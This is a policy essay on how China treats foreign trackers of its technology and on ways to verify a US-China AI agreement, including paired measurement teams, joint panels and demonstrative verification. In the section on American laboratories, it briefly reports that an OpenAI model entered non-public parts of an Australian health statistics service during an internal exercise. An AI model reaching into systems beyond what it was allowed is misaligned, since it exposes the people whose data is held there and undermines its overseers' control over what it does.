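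TechInsights' work since 2023 had revealed how far Huawei still relied on foreign chips, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Blacklists Researcher That Exposed Huawei Chip Secrets* (2025). The firm helped show that TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, had made Huawei's Ascend 910B AI chip despite American sanctions. Tom's Hardware's *China bans research company that helped unearth Huawei's use of TSMC tech* reported that TSMC faced a possible $1 billion fine as a result. Some of the firm's work was more welcome in China, such as its 2023 finding that a new Huawei phone contained a surprisingly advanced processor made by a Chinese manufacturer.

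The commerce ministry (MOFCOM) did not claim that any of these findings was wrong. It accused the listed organisations collectively of military cooperation with Taiwan, "egregious statements" about China and helping foreign governments to suppress Chinese companies. It did not say which charge applied to which organisation, but only the last obviously fits TechInsights, which takes chips apart to analyse them. Being accurate did not protect the firm and, if anything, counted against it, because officials who enforce sanctions need accurate teardowns.

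A trade truce a month later did not help the firm. Xinhua's *China adjusts unreliable entity list measures for some US firms* (2025) describes relief for American companies that Beijing listed in March and April 2025, but not for those added in October. Digital Policy Alert's *China* records the order as in force.

TechInsights can still buy Chinese products in other countries, but the ban probably makes it harder to get chips that Huawei sells mostly in China and information it used to get from Chinese suppliers. A tracker that estimates China's stock of AI chips might worry about similar treatment if American officials used its figures to tighten export controls. The rules cover foreign individuals as well as organisations, and according to CISTEC's translation, the ministry can list them without first investigating if it considers the facts clear. None of the seven trackers in the table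 was on the October list.

### A ranking that China left and rejoined

China took part voluntarily in TOP500, a Western-run ranking of supercomputers. Published twice a year since 1993, the list ranks machines by how fast they solve a large system of linear equations. Owners usually submit their own results, so a government that controls a machine can decide whether to disclose it.

China first topped the TOP500 supercomputer ranking in 2010, according to The Express Tribune (2026), and traded the lead with the United States and Japan for years. Washington then began restricting technology sales to Chinese supercomputing centres and manufacturers. Tom's Hardware writes that China stopped submitting its fastest systems around 2021, after such restrictions hit the centre that housed its Sunway machines. The Express Tribune says the break came in 2023. Both dates may be partly right if China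 stopped submitting its fastest machines before the rest.

Hsiao reports in *China's influence wanes in global supercomputing rankings amid US restrictions* that the number of Chinese systems on the global supercomputer list fell from 134 in June 2023 to 62 in November 2024. A Chinese scientist told the South China Morning Post that submissions had "halted indefinitely" because of worsening relations with the United States. Once submissions slowed, some of the decline would have been automatic, because older machines drop off the list as faster ones join.

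The Chinese supercomputers missing from the Top500 ranking existed, and two of them, OceanLight and Tianhe-3, appeared in scientific papers. Chik quotes Jack Dongarra, a founder of the ranking, in *No sign of China's new supercomputers among world's Top500* as saying that their absence distorted the historical record. Dongarra has also said that Chinese researchers told him they were not allowed to submit their machines, and that the purpose was to avoid American attention.

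China's own ranking supports that explanation. A Chinese computing society publishes a list of the country's 100 fastest machines, but the 2024 edition left out every known Chinese exascale system (one that can do a billion billion calculations a second). Data Center Dynamics reported that the fastest machine listed ran at less than half that speed. If Beijing had objected only to Western rankings, it could have put the exascale machines on the Chinese one. It seems to have worried about what Washington would do with the information, whoever published it.

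In June 2026 China returned to TOP500 in first place. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) describes a machine in Shenzhen that reached 2.198 exaflops (billion billion calculations a second), about a fifth faster than the American system it displaced. It runs on processors designed in China. Addison Snell, who heads a supercomputing research firm, told The Express Tribune that he was surprised by China's decision to submit the machine, but not by its speed. Other experts thought China wanted recognition for its chip design. China also had less to fear from exposure by then, since American export controls can't as easily damage a machine built on Chinese processors.

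China's return to the list has been limited, as TOP500 (2026) reported no big Chinese system other than LineShine in its November list. The ranking is also a weak guide to AI computing, since LineShine came only fourth in a test closer to the lower-precision arithmetic that AI relies on. Other countries have machines missing from the list too. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California told The Express Tribune that LineShine would not make the top five if the big cloud-computing companies submitted their systems.

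China's experience with TOP500 suggests that Beijing does not always object to a Western organisation publishing figures about Chinese technology. It took part when it could choose what to reveal and stayed away when the information might attract sanctions. Such a ranking can show what China has chosen to disclose, but a machine's absence from the list is no evidence that it doesn't exist.

### The reply to a government accusation

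Beijing was more combative when American agencies accused Chinese companies of copying American AI models by distilling them without permission. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers often distil their own large models to make smaller, cheaper ones.

CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* describes an early stage of the argument, which concerned Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026. The ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation was widespread in both countries.

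On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, published a joint advisory naming six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026) reports that the advisory listed the American models each company had allegedly targeted and described how the companies routed their requests. The advisory also alleged that teams shared premium subscriptions bought in bulk, and it disputed the low training cost that had made DeepSeek famous.

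The foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, said the next day that she had not read the specific reports. She credited China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation, and urged Washington to stop making unfounded accusations, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). Stan observes that her reply addressed none of the allegations against particular companies, and that the companies had not publicly rebutted them either.

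The commerce ministry gave a longer rebuttal, reported in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). Its spokesperson called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and said some American companies had disclosed distilling many Chinese models. The spokesperson also accused Washington of protecting a monopoly, pointed to the planned US-China dialogue on AI, and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acted against Chinese companies.

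Part of this argument is serious, because Washington is applying a double standard if American companies distil Chinese models and face no complaint. But the two cases may not be equivalent, since Chinese developers release many of their models for anyone to use and adapt, while the leading American companies sell access under terms that restrict copying. The ministry's defence of distillation also seems to conflict with its denial. The two are compatible if the ministry objects only to the charge of malicious copying on an industrial scale, but then it has not said whether the six companies distilled American models at all.

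Beijing had good reason to ask for the evidence, because the American agencies had an obvious interest in the dispute and outsiders cannot easily inspect the records behind such an advisory. Neither Mao nor the commerce ministry asked for it in their reported statements.

Beijing reacted most strongly to this advisory and to TechInsights, both times when the evidence could bring penalties on Chinese companies or their suppliers. A group of American security agencies wrote the advisory, while TechInsights is a private Canadian firm. CAISI is also part of the US government, yet Beijing is not known to have replied to its low marks for DeepSeek. These few cases suggest that Beijing cares more about the consequences of a finding than about whether a government wrote it, much as it seemed to care more about the subject than the source in the disputes over Xinjiang and the silos. China's treatment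 of TOP500 also fits this pattern.

### China's own trackers

Chinese organisations measure some of the same things. CAICT has run an AI safety benchmark since April 2024. Ding, who writes ChinAI, checked three important Chinese safety benchmarks and found that only CAICT's had regular updates. The first edition tested models for a desire for power and hostility to humanity, but the May 2025 update was narrower, covering only hallucination, the tendency to present false statements as fact. CAICT's safety report included hallucination results for fifteen models, all with error rates above 10%.

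Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, runs a risk-monitoring platform that tests Chinese and foreign models for dangers such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. British and American government testers do some of the same work. Many Chinese models are free to download, so testers in all three countries can examine the same systems.

An American official could reasonably ask whom CAICT and Concordia AI serve, as Beijing does about CAISI. CAICT works under the industry ministry, which wants Chinese AI companies to succeed, just as the Commerce Department wants American ones to. Concordia AI is not a government body, but it operates under Chinese law, including the revised counter-espionage law, and may find it harder than METR to publish findings that embarrass its government.

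## Could Beijing accept these trackers under an agreement, and on what terms?

Washington and Beijing have no AI agreement that a tracker could help verify. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (Global Times, 2026) reports an announcement by China's commerce ministry that the two countries held the first AI dialogue under their trade consultations in September 2026. About a year earlier, the same ministry had forbidden anyone in China to send data to TechInsights.

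### What the two governments have agreed

When Xi Jinping visited Washington that month, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. The White House said both leaders had decided to call the technology "super intelligence", but Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) calls it artificial intelligence. The White House fact sheet doesn't define an incident, as *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) points out. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that the visit produced no formal AI agreement.

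On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before their release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the dialogue did not list that topic. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements don't specify who would staff the incident channel or what should happen after an alert.

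Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Nine days later, neither side had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Neither summit's reported terms provide for verification. It is unclear whether the dialogue's next round, due in November, took place separately from the Shenzhen meeting.

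China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, doesn't yet consider arms control a suitable framework for AI, partly because negotiators lack the necessary data. It also reports that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, suggested starting with limited exchanges about worrying incidents, including discussions of what is already public. Trackers could help with both the missing data and these exchanges, since their work needs no government secrets.

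### Chinese views on rules and outside checks

Chinese officials have talked more about who should make AI rules than about how to check compliance. On 28 September a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI. He also wanted exchanges with the United States to continue based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). In October the foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the two countries should discuss rules and standards that could apply worldwide, Xinhua reported. Neither man's reported remarks mention verification, and a state can support worldwide rules while refusing to let foreigners check whether it follows them.

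China's bluntest claim of sovereignty over outside measurement is still the vice-minister's statement in 2012 that only the government could publish air-quality data. If Beijing said the same about data centres, it would not accept American trackers in an agreement, though it could still use their figures informally.

People at China's main AI conference, held in Shanghai in July 2026, sounded more flexible in private. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), published by the Asia Society, an American organisation, describes unprompted support for an international standard for evaluating AI safety, modelled on the IAEA. At one session, speakers argued that China and the United States could keep their own laws if they agreed on shared terms, a format for reporting incidents, and tests that both would recognise. They cited the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement,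 which the United States and the Soviet Union made while expecting to remain adversaries. These are second-hand accounts of what mostly unnamed people said, so they are weak evidence of what the Chinese government would sign.

The same people doubted that Washington would honour an agreement. Contacts close to Chinese regulators also said that "safety" in practice meant controlling information, and Graylin expects proposals on the risk of losing control of AI to win little support. Triolo was more hopeful, and saw Xi's remarks on AI safety at the conference as a sign that China's thinking had broadened.

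Washington resists outside control at least as strongly as Beijing does. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan. Washington could therefore reject an arrangement that gave an international body power over American laboratories before Beijing had to decide whether to accept it.

### Would Beijing believe an American tracker about American laboratories?

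Suppose an agreement limited what AI laboratories could do, and Epoch AI or METR reported that an American company had broken the limit. The report would hurt a company from the tracker's own country, perhaps one that gives the tracker free access to its models. Beijing should find the accusation more credible because the tracker had reasons not to make it. With the invented figures used earlier, an accusation from an analyst friendly to the accused raises the estimated probability of a violation from 10% to 82%.

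But if the agreement is working, trackers will mostly find nothing wrong. A friendly analyst's all-clear lowers the same 10% suspicion only to 6%. American trackers would therefore be useful to Beijing when they reported a violation, but would give it little reassurance when they reported none.

This may underrate some trackers. METR, for example, takes no company money and has a professional reason to find problems. But Beijing may find it hard to tell whether METR is silent because a laboratory is complying or because METR wants to keep its access.

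American companies sometimes supply evidence against their own interest. OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026, EconoTimes reports. Beijing has little reason to doubt that admission, but more reason to question OpenAI's statement that it found no evidence of access to individual patients' records, because OpenAI would want people to believe it.

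### Would Beijing concede an American finding about China?

Beijing is in a different position when a finding concerns a Chinese data centre, because it usually knows the truth already or can find out. Its answer depends on how much it would lose by conceding the point, which at present could be a lot. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. An estimate of how much they rent would help Washington enforce that policy as well as verify an AI agreement.

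Beijing would therefore have good reason to ask Washington for a promise not to use figures produced under the agreement for sanctions or export controls. The promise would be hard to enforce, because American officials can't forget a published number and could say they had learned the same thing elsewhere. Washington could make a more tangible gesture by removing some Chinese companies from its restriction lists, which Graylin and colleagues say was the most frequent request they heard in Shanghai. In return, Beijing could exempt named trackers from its ban on sending data abroad. Critics would say that Washington was giving up leverage for goodwill.

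Beijing might accept two kinds of finding more easily. One is an all-clear. If an American tracker found that a Chinese site complied, Chinese officials could quote the result as readily as state media quoted the AI Index. Third states should take it seriously too, since an all-clear from a hostile analyst lowers a 10% suspicion of a violation to about 3%. But American sceptics could reply that the tracker had looked only at the sites it knew about.

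The other is a finding that tells Beijing something new. Chinese laboratories still train their most advanced models largely on foreign hardware, accessed through partners abroad, according to Graylin and colleagues. A ministry in Beijing may not know how much computing power each company rents. If a tracker sent its estimate privately, the government could make a company comply without admitting anything. That would count as acceptance on the scale used here.

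### What can a tracker verify?

An agreement on AI would need checks that no outside observer can carry out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) identifies two tasks for governments: confirming that declared computers are doing what their owners claim, and confirming that nobody is using undeclared ones. Its main proposals include security features in chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, staff interviews and whistleblower protection. It lists satellite images and open-source information only as less robust supplements.

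Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also doubt that outsiders could reliably find secret data centres, and recommend tracking the chips. They warn that a developer could train one large model across several smaller sites. If the agreement limited only the size of each site, trackers could estimate every site correctly and still miss the violation.

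Trackers can still estimate how large a known site is, how much power it uses and how quickly it is growing. These estimates may justify a question to the government concerned, but are seldom enough to establish a violation. Beijing would also find it easier to accept trackers that only help raise questions, because an American organisation would not be judging China.

### Better disclosure and methods that others can rerun

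Trackers could publish more about their funding and their work for governments without anyone's permission. This would help third states decide how far to trust them. Disclosure alone probably wouldn't persuade Beijing, which used ASPI's detailed accounts mainly to attack it. A fuller list of Epoch AI's donors would still show that most of its money comes from one American foundation.

Beijing is more likely to accept a method that Chinese teams can rerun, because they wouldn't have to trust the people who devised it. Rerunning a method is easiest with models that anyone can download. An American and a Chinese laboratory can both run Moonshot's open models on the same questions and look for the cause if their scores differ. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-supported research institute, already maintains a testing system called OpenCompass that covers hundreds of benchmarks, according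 to Graylin and colleagues.

The leading American models are harder to check in this way because they are closed. A Chinese team could test them only through the access their developers allowed, so an agreement based on rerunning tests would expose Chinese developers more than American ones. Some tests, like CAISI's PortBench, also have to stay private. For these, the two sides could each write half of a secret test and release it only after both had run it.

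Anyone can buy a satellite image of a data centre and repeat a measurement, but a tracker's estimate may also rely on purchased trade records or confidential sources that it can't pass on. For an agreement, the tracker would need to produce a separate estimate using only evidence it can share, even if that widened the range.

### Paired trackers: an invented example

Paired trackers are two organisations, one from each side, that measure the same thing by an agreed method and compare results. An agreement might, for example, limit every AI data centre to 200 megawatts (MW) of electric power, though neither government has proposed this. An American team and a Chinese team would each study a site in China, using satellite images of its cooling equipment and electricity substation. The American team might estimate that the site uses 210 to 320 MW, and the Chinese team 150 to 240 MW.

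Both teams consider 210 to 240 MW possible, and that whole overlap exceeds the limit, so they ask the Chinese government for an explanation. Suppose each team's ranges contain the true figure nine times out of ten. Each team is then wrong one time in ten, so both are right, and the true figure lies in the overlap, at least eight times out of ten.

The site may not be breaking the limit. If it draws 230 MW but a sixth of that runs the cooling, the computers use only about 192 MW. The answer depends on whether the limit covers the site's total power or only the computers' power, so the two governments would have to define that before anyone measured.

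The overlap is weaker evidence than it looks. The Chinese range includes 150 to 200 MW, so the Chinese team alone would not have reported a violation. It has agreed only that 210 to 240 MW is possible, and only the American team has ruled out anything below 210 MW. Beijing could fairly object if Washington called this a joint finding that China had cheated, but it would have less reason to object if Washington only asked a question about it.

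Governments might also press the teams to change their ranges, with different results depending on which team gives way.

| What happens | American range (MW) | Chinese range (MW) | Overlap (MW) | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither team changes its range | 210–320 | 150–240 | 210–240 | Both ask for an explanation |
| Chinese team widens its range | 210–320 | 100–300 | 210–300 | Both still ask |
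| American team widens its range | 180–320 | 150–240 | 180–240 | No request, since the site may comply |
| Chinese team narrows its range | 210–320 | 150–200 | None | The teams compare images and assumptions |

Pressing the Chinese team to give a wider range wouldn't protect the site. Its range would still overlap with the American one above the 200 MW limit, although Beijing could then say that the result was just the American estimate. Pressing the American team to reduce its lower figure would protect the site, because that figure keeps the overlap above the limit. Washington might apply that pressure before a summit, much as Seoul played down the CSIS report on North Korean missile bases to protect its own diplomacy.

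The Chinese team could remove the overlap only by claiming more precision, which is risky. If it narrowed its range from 150 to 240 MW down to 150 to 200 MW, a meter reading of 215 MW would fall within the original range but outside the new one.

The teams could submit their ranges at the same time, so that neither could adjust its range after seeing the other's. They could also practise on sites whose power use both governments disclose afterwards. A standard score for a 90% range is its width plus 20 times the distance by which it misses the true figure, and lower is better. If a practice site used 230 MW, the range of 210 to 320 would score 110, and the range of 180 to 320 would score 140. A team that regularly widened its ranges to avoid trouble would have a visibly worse record.

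Beijing would probably insist that both teams also estimate American sites. That would give it a Chinese check on American laboratories, and it would likely trust that check more than anything METR or Epoch AI publishes. But running two teams would be expensive, and they could disagree indefinitely if neither government had to answer their questions.

### A joint panel and possible hosts

On a mixed panel, analysts from both sides would have to write one report. Chinese experts on the UN's North Korea panel stayed involved for years and recorded their objections in footnotes, so a mixed panel can produce evidence even when its members disagree.

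American and Chinese AI researchers have some experience writing documents together. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a student essay that won a runner-up prize, describes twelve rounds of dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University in Beijing, which produced a shared glossary of AI terms. It also describes the Singapore Consensus of 2025, a statement of research priorities signed by 88 people from 11 countries. But writing a glossary doesn't require anyone to accuse a country of a violation, as a joint panel might have to. If the panel needed unanimity, it might never report a violation. If it didn't, its Chinese members might leave after the first serious accusation.

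Singapore is a plausible host. It organised the conference behind the 2025 statement, which China Focus cites as evidence that third countries can bring both sides together. A secretariat there could also keep sensitive files outside American and Chinese jurisdiction. But basing a group there wouldn't change who funds or staffs it, as Open Nuclear Network's time in Vienna suggests. Moonshot has also allegedly used advanced Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to Graylin and colleagues, so the panel might have to investigate Singapore's neighbours.

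The UN's scientific panel on AI comes closest to what Beijing says it wants. The General Assembly created it in 2025, with 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and summarise existing research. Beijing would find it difficult to dismiss their report as American. But the panel can't inspect a data centre, and an annual summary is too slow to settle a dispute about one site. The panel could more usefully assess whether a method of estimating power use is sound, before China or the US applied it to the other. Washington might reject even that as a step towards the global governance that Kratsios opposes.

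Beijing would be even more comfortable with the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which is based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries, reportedly including Russia, Indonesia and Brazil, signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. No major Western democracy joined. If WAICO cleared China, Washington would have the same reason to doubt the finding as Beijing has when an American tracker clears OpenAI. A WAICO report that China had broken a rule would be very persuasive, but a young organisation in Shanghai is unlikely to publish one.

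WAICO plans mainly to provide training and access to computing for developing countries, not verification. Graylin and colleagues still suggest that Western countries seek observer status and take part in technical work on evaluation standards. This would be an easy way to reach third states that might one day have to judge between American and Chinese evidence.

### Letting China prove its own compliance

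Patton and Podvig propose "demonstrative verification", in which a state makes a promise and then publicly proves that it is keeping its word. This needs no treaty or foreign inspectors. The state designs the procedure so that outsiders can check the result with commercial satellites and other open tools, and publishes the procedure in advance.

In their main example, a country has 300 missile silos and promises to keep missiles in no more than 100 of them. It publishes the locations of all 300 and makes a secret numbered list of 200 empty ones. It then publishes a hash of each entry, a code that nobody can work backwards to reveal the entry. The country can no longer change its list, because an altered entry would not produce the published code.

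Every six months, a public source of random numbers picks entries from the list. Patton and Podvig suggest a service at the University of Chile that draws on earthquake signals and public transport data, or a European lottery. The country reveals which silos those entries stand for and opens one of them the next day for satellites to photograph. Patton and Podvig consider a day too short to remove a missile.

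A country that secretly kept 150 missiles would have only 150 empty silos, so if it gave 200 different locations, 50 would be false. Each random draw would have a one in four chance of picking a false one, and the chance of exposure would reach 68% after four draws, which would take two years. The country could avoid exposure by unloading 50 missiles before every demonstration and reloading them afterwards, but satellites would probably notice 100 operations every six months.

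Patton and Podvig suggest that China could use the method to show that most of its new silos are empty. But Beijing has never confirmed that they are silos, so it would first have to give up the ambiguity that Hu Xijin defended.

For AI, China might list all its large data centres, promise that none exceeds 200 MW and publish hashes of their daily electricity readings. It would then reveal the reading for a randomly chosen site and date. Trackers in any country could compare that reading with images of the site's cooling equipment taken that day. Beijing would keep control of the data and present the result as its own achievement. An American tracker that confirmed the figure would be supporting a Chinese claim rather than accusing China.

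The method works less well for data centres than for silos. The hash China publishes proves that nobody has altered the reading since, but the meter may have been wrong or rigged from the start. A random draw can't choose a site that China left off the list, and outsiders may have trouble finding a hidden data centre. The electricity reading also doesn't show what the computers were doing. Washington has most reason to worry about the list, because China entered one supercomputer in the TOP500 and withheld others.

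Even so, demonstrative verification requires the least of Beijing politically, and it could supply known figures for paired teams to practise on. If China wanted the reciprocity that Guo asked for, the United States would have to publish readings too. American companies might resist, since competitors could use electricity data to work out when a company was training a new model.

### Legal risk in China and distrust in Washington

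Every arrangement with a Chinese team depends on researchers who could be breaking the law by taking part. Under China's revised counter-espionage law, a researcher who sent an American partner an estimate of a Chinese data centre's power use could not be sure whether the police would consider this legal, even if the estimate used only public information.

The Chinese team would therefore need written permission that named the data, the foreign partner and what the team could publish. Velikhov's agreement gave Soviet seismologists official cover of this kind, though the army still switched off the instruments. The teams could reduce the risk by exchanging only their ranges and commercial images, and keeping Chinese records in China. Researchers would still have to worry that officials would view the permitted work with suspicion if relations later worsened.

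Official permission would make the Chinese team less credible in Washington, because the state would probably approve only people it trusted. Western researchers already wonder whether a Chinese co-author's views are independent, according to China Focus. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has the technical skill to join such a project, but it builds its own advanced models and depends partly on the government. Graylin and colleagues found little public evidence that the lab could demand access to other Chinese companies' models before release. Epoch AI also has ties to companies it measures, so a conflict of interest can't justify excluding only the Chinese side.

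American officials should judge a Chinese team's findings the same way Beijing should judge an American tracker's, and give the most weight to admissions against China's interest. In the invented example, the Chinese team's statement that the site might use as much as 240 MW is more useful to Washington than a statement that the site complied.

A good record at the practice sites would give Washington a better reason to trust the team than its nationality or funding. Building that record would take years, as would building the American team's record with Beijing. Until then, each government would probably act on a joint estimate only if its own intelligence agreed. Third states without such intelligence might find the joint estimate useful much sooner.
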